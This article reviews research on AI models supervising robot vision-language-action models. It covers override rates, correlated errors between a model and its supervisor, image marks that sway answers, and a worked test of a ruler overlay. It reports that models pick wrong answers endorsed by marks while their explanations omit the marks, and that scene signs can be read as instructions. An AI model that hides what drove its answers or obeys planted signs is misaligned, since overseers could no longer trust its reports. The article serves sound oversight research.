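If a VLA succeeds 90% of the time, a supervisor that rescues 30% of its failures adds 3 percentage points to the success rate, but spoiling one in 30 of its successes cancels the gain. If the VLA always fails, the supervisor has no successes to spoil, so every rescue is a net gain.

The share of proposals a supervisor accepts doesn't show whether its judgment is good. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on the new tasks, where MolmoAct was failing, as on the familiar ones. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted far fewer on the new tasks, which suggests that they recognised the failures even when they could not correct them. The measure is also strict, since even a slight change to one of the seven numbers counts as an override.

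Unnecessary interventions are a problem for simpler monitors too. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied alarms that stop a robot and restart its task. Its VLAs failed 11% to 14% of the time. Even if a detector spotted every failure immediately, the restarts would outweigh the benefit of stopping early once it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The calculation counts only time and restarts, so a monitor that prevents injuries could justify more false alarms.

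Berman and colleagues reported results with the cursor and other visual aids only for models that moved the arm directly, so we don't know whether a cursor would make a supervisor override less often. A cursor might reduce overrides if the supervisor intervenes because it misjudges where the gripper is, but it could also make an overconfident supervisor intervene more.

### Reasons that mention a mark

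A supervisor who reads that an obstacle is "to the left of the crosshair" has a specific, plausible reason to accept the model's decision. But a robot dog walked into a trash can after its model output exactly this explanation. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) offer larger-scale evidence from simple pictures in *Beyond What They Say*. They asked models about the colour of a polygon and sometimes added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the endorsed wrong answer on 44 of 50 pictures that it had answered correctly without marks. In 40 of these 44 cases, its explanation never mentioned the marks. When the researchers also endorsed the wrong answer in the text of the question, the model chose it more often, 49 times, but its explanation omitted both hints only six times.

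In a comparison of 40 pictures with both hints, asking the model to describe the visual evidence and mention any hints reduced unacknowledged errors from six to zero, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer 39 times.

Correct marks had almost as large an effect as wrong ones. Across all 100 pictures, the model answered 50 correctly without marks, 91 with marks supporting the right answer, and 4 with marks supporting a wrong one. Rahimiakbar and colleagues note that helpful marks can supply the answer, so the rise to 91 does not show better visual reasoning.

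These marks suggested an answer, whereas a crosshair or ruler only provides a reference, so applying the results to robot overlays is an inference. It is reasonable because models can also treat a reference mark as the answer, as the untrained model did with landmarks in the drone tests. A supervisor should therefore check any reasoning that mentions a mark against the scene. Signs in the scene pose a related problem because a model may mistake them for instructions, as Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*.

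### Two models and one overlay

Adding a second model as a supervisor helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 3.25% if their errors have a correlation of 0.25. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that correlation between language models judging the same written claims. The models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false claims. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

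Neither paper tested robots or overlays, but an overlay shared by a model and its supervisor adds a possible cause of error for both. If a knock to the camera moves a crosshair 20 pixels, a supervisor that sees the same marked image receives the same false reference. It may then confirm the model's mistake, and its agreement would look like independent evidence. Giving the supervisor the unmarked image would remove this shared cause of error, but not the weaknesses the two models have in common. A different type of sensor offers more independence.

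For similar reasons, the results of a safety test with an overlay apply only to the combination tested, which includes the model, the prompt, the drawing software and the robot's controls. Berman and colleagues conclude that evaluations should treat a model's access to tools and controls as part of the system, because small changes to that access can greatly alter what it can do.

Developers can estimate some of this risk beforehand. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured how much 30 models relied on a word pasted into an image. These measurements predicted which models would wrongly report an absent object when a real sticker in the scene had that object's name on it.

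### What marks offer a supervisor

"Object 6" refers to one outline in a file, whereas "the mug by the kettle" may be ambiguous in a cluttered kitchen. A person can approve an action on object 6, the robot's software can look up its position, and a second program can check that the gripper is moving toward it. When something goes wrong, the saved image shows which object had that number then.

Software can measure how much a HomeGuard box overlaps with the object it is meant to mark, whereas a written explanation needs a person or another model to judge it. A motion planner can also treat the box as an area to avoid. In one demonstration, HomeGuard marked a laptop as a danger, and the planned movement was to set the laptop aside before pouring the liquid.

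Such a record shows what the model chose, but not why, or whether the number was on the right object. It is most useful when someone compares it with a source that was not used to draw the marks.

### A worked check

Suppose a robot dog moves through a building and its model has to report obstacles. The camera image is 640 pixels wide, and software adds a ruler along the bottom with eight letters, A to H, each covering 80 pixels. In one image, a bucket is centred at pixel 280, above the letter D. The dog also carries a laser scanner, which measures the direction and distance of objects and is not used to draw the ruler.

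The developers save 200 pictures and the matching scanner readings from many different walks. Some pictures show empty corridors, and others show obstacles in or beside the dog's path. The developers then ask the model where the nearest obstacle is in seven versions of each picture. The table uses the bucket as an example.

| Version | Correct answer | What another answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
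| Usual ruler | D | The model misjudged the position or misread the ruler |
| Usual ruler, asked again | D | The model's answers vary at random |
| No ruler, answer on a scale of 0 to 1000 | 438 | The model needs the ruler to perceive the position or to report it |
| Letters shifted one place to the right | C | If D, the model is not reading the letters |
| Letters reversed | E | If D, the model assumes the usual order |
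| Whole picture mirrored, then the usual ruler added | E | If D, the answer doesn't depend on where the bucket is |
| Grey image with the usual ruler | "I can't see" | If any letter, the model is guessing |

Suppose the model names the right letter in 90% of the pictures with the usual ruler. When the letters are shifted, it gives the new letter in 40% and the old one in 48%. Its answer changes in only 4% when the developers repeat the same question, so chance doesn't explain why it repeats the old letters. The model can evidently locate things roughly, but it often guesses the letter from an assumed layout, so it would appear reliable as long as the ruler stayed the same.

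Next, the developers compare the answers with the scanner. If the camera's focal length is 320 pixels, the letter D covers directions from straight ahead to

arctan(80/320) ≈ 14° to the left

The bucket's centre is 40 pixels left of the middle of the picture, or about 7°. If the scanner measures 1 metre to the bucket, that puts its centre about 12 centimetres left of the dog's centre line. A dog that extends 15 centimetres to each side would hit it. The developers therefore also ask the model whether the path is clear, and count how often its answer is yes when the scanner shows an obstacle.

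If the model makes no such mistake in n independent pictures with a blocked path, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 pictures. Pictures from the same walk are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger unless each picture comes from a different walk.

Developers can also run part of the check while the robot works. De Curtò and colleagues had two models judge each highway picture and its mirror image, giving four votes on whether a car was dangerously close. Treating two or more votes for danger as a warning gave a balanced accuracy of 95.4% on 272 pictures that the researchers had not used to choose the models or the threshold. When they left tied votes to another program, balanced accuracy on the remaining 82.4% of pictures rose to 97.3%. The test used simulated pictures and covered only distance, so steering remained with ordinary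 software.

When the model and the scanner disagree, the robot dog could slow down and ask a person. The scanner can miss glass because laser light often passes through it, so the dog would also need an ultrasonic or contact sensor near a glass door like the one Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward.
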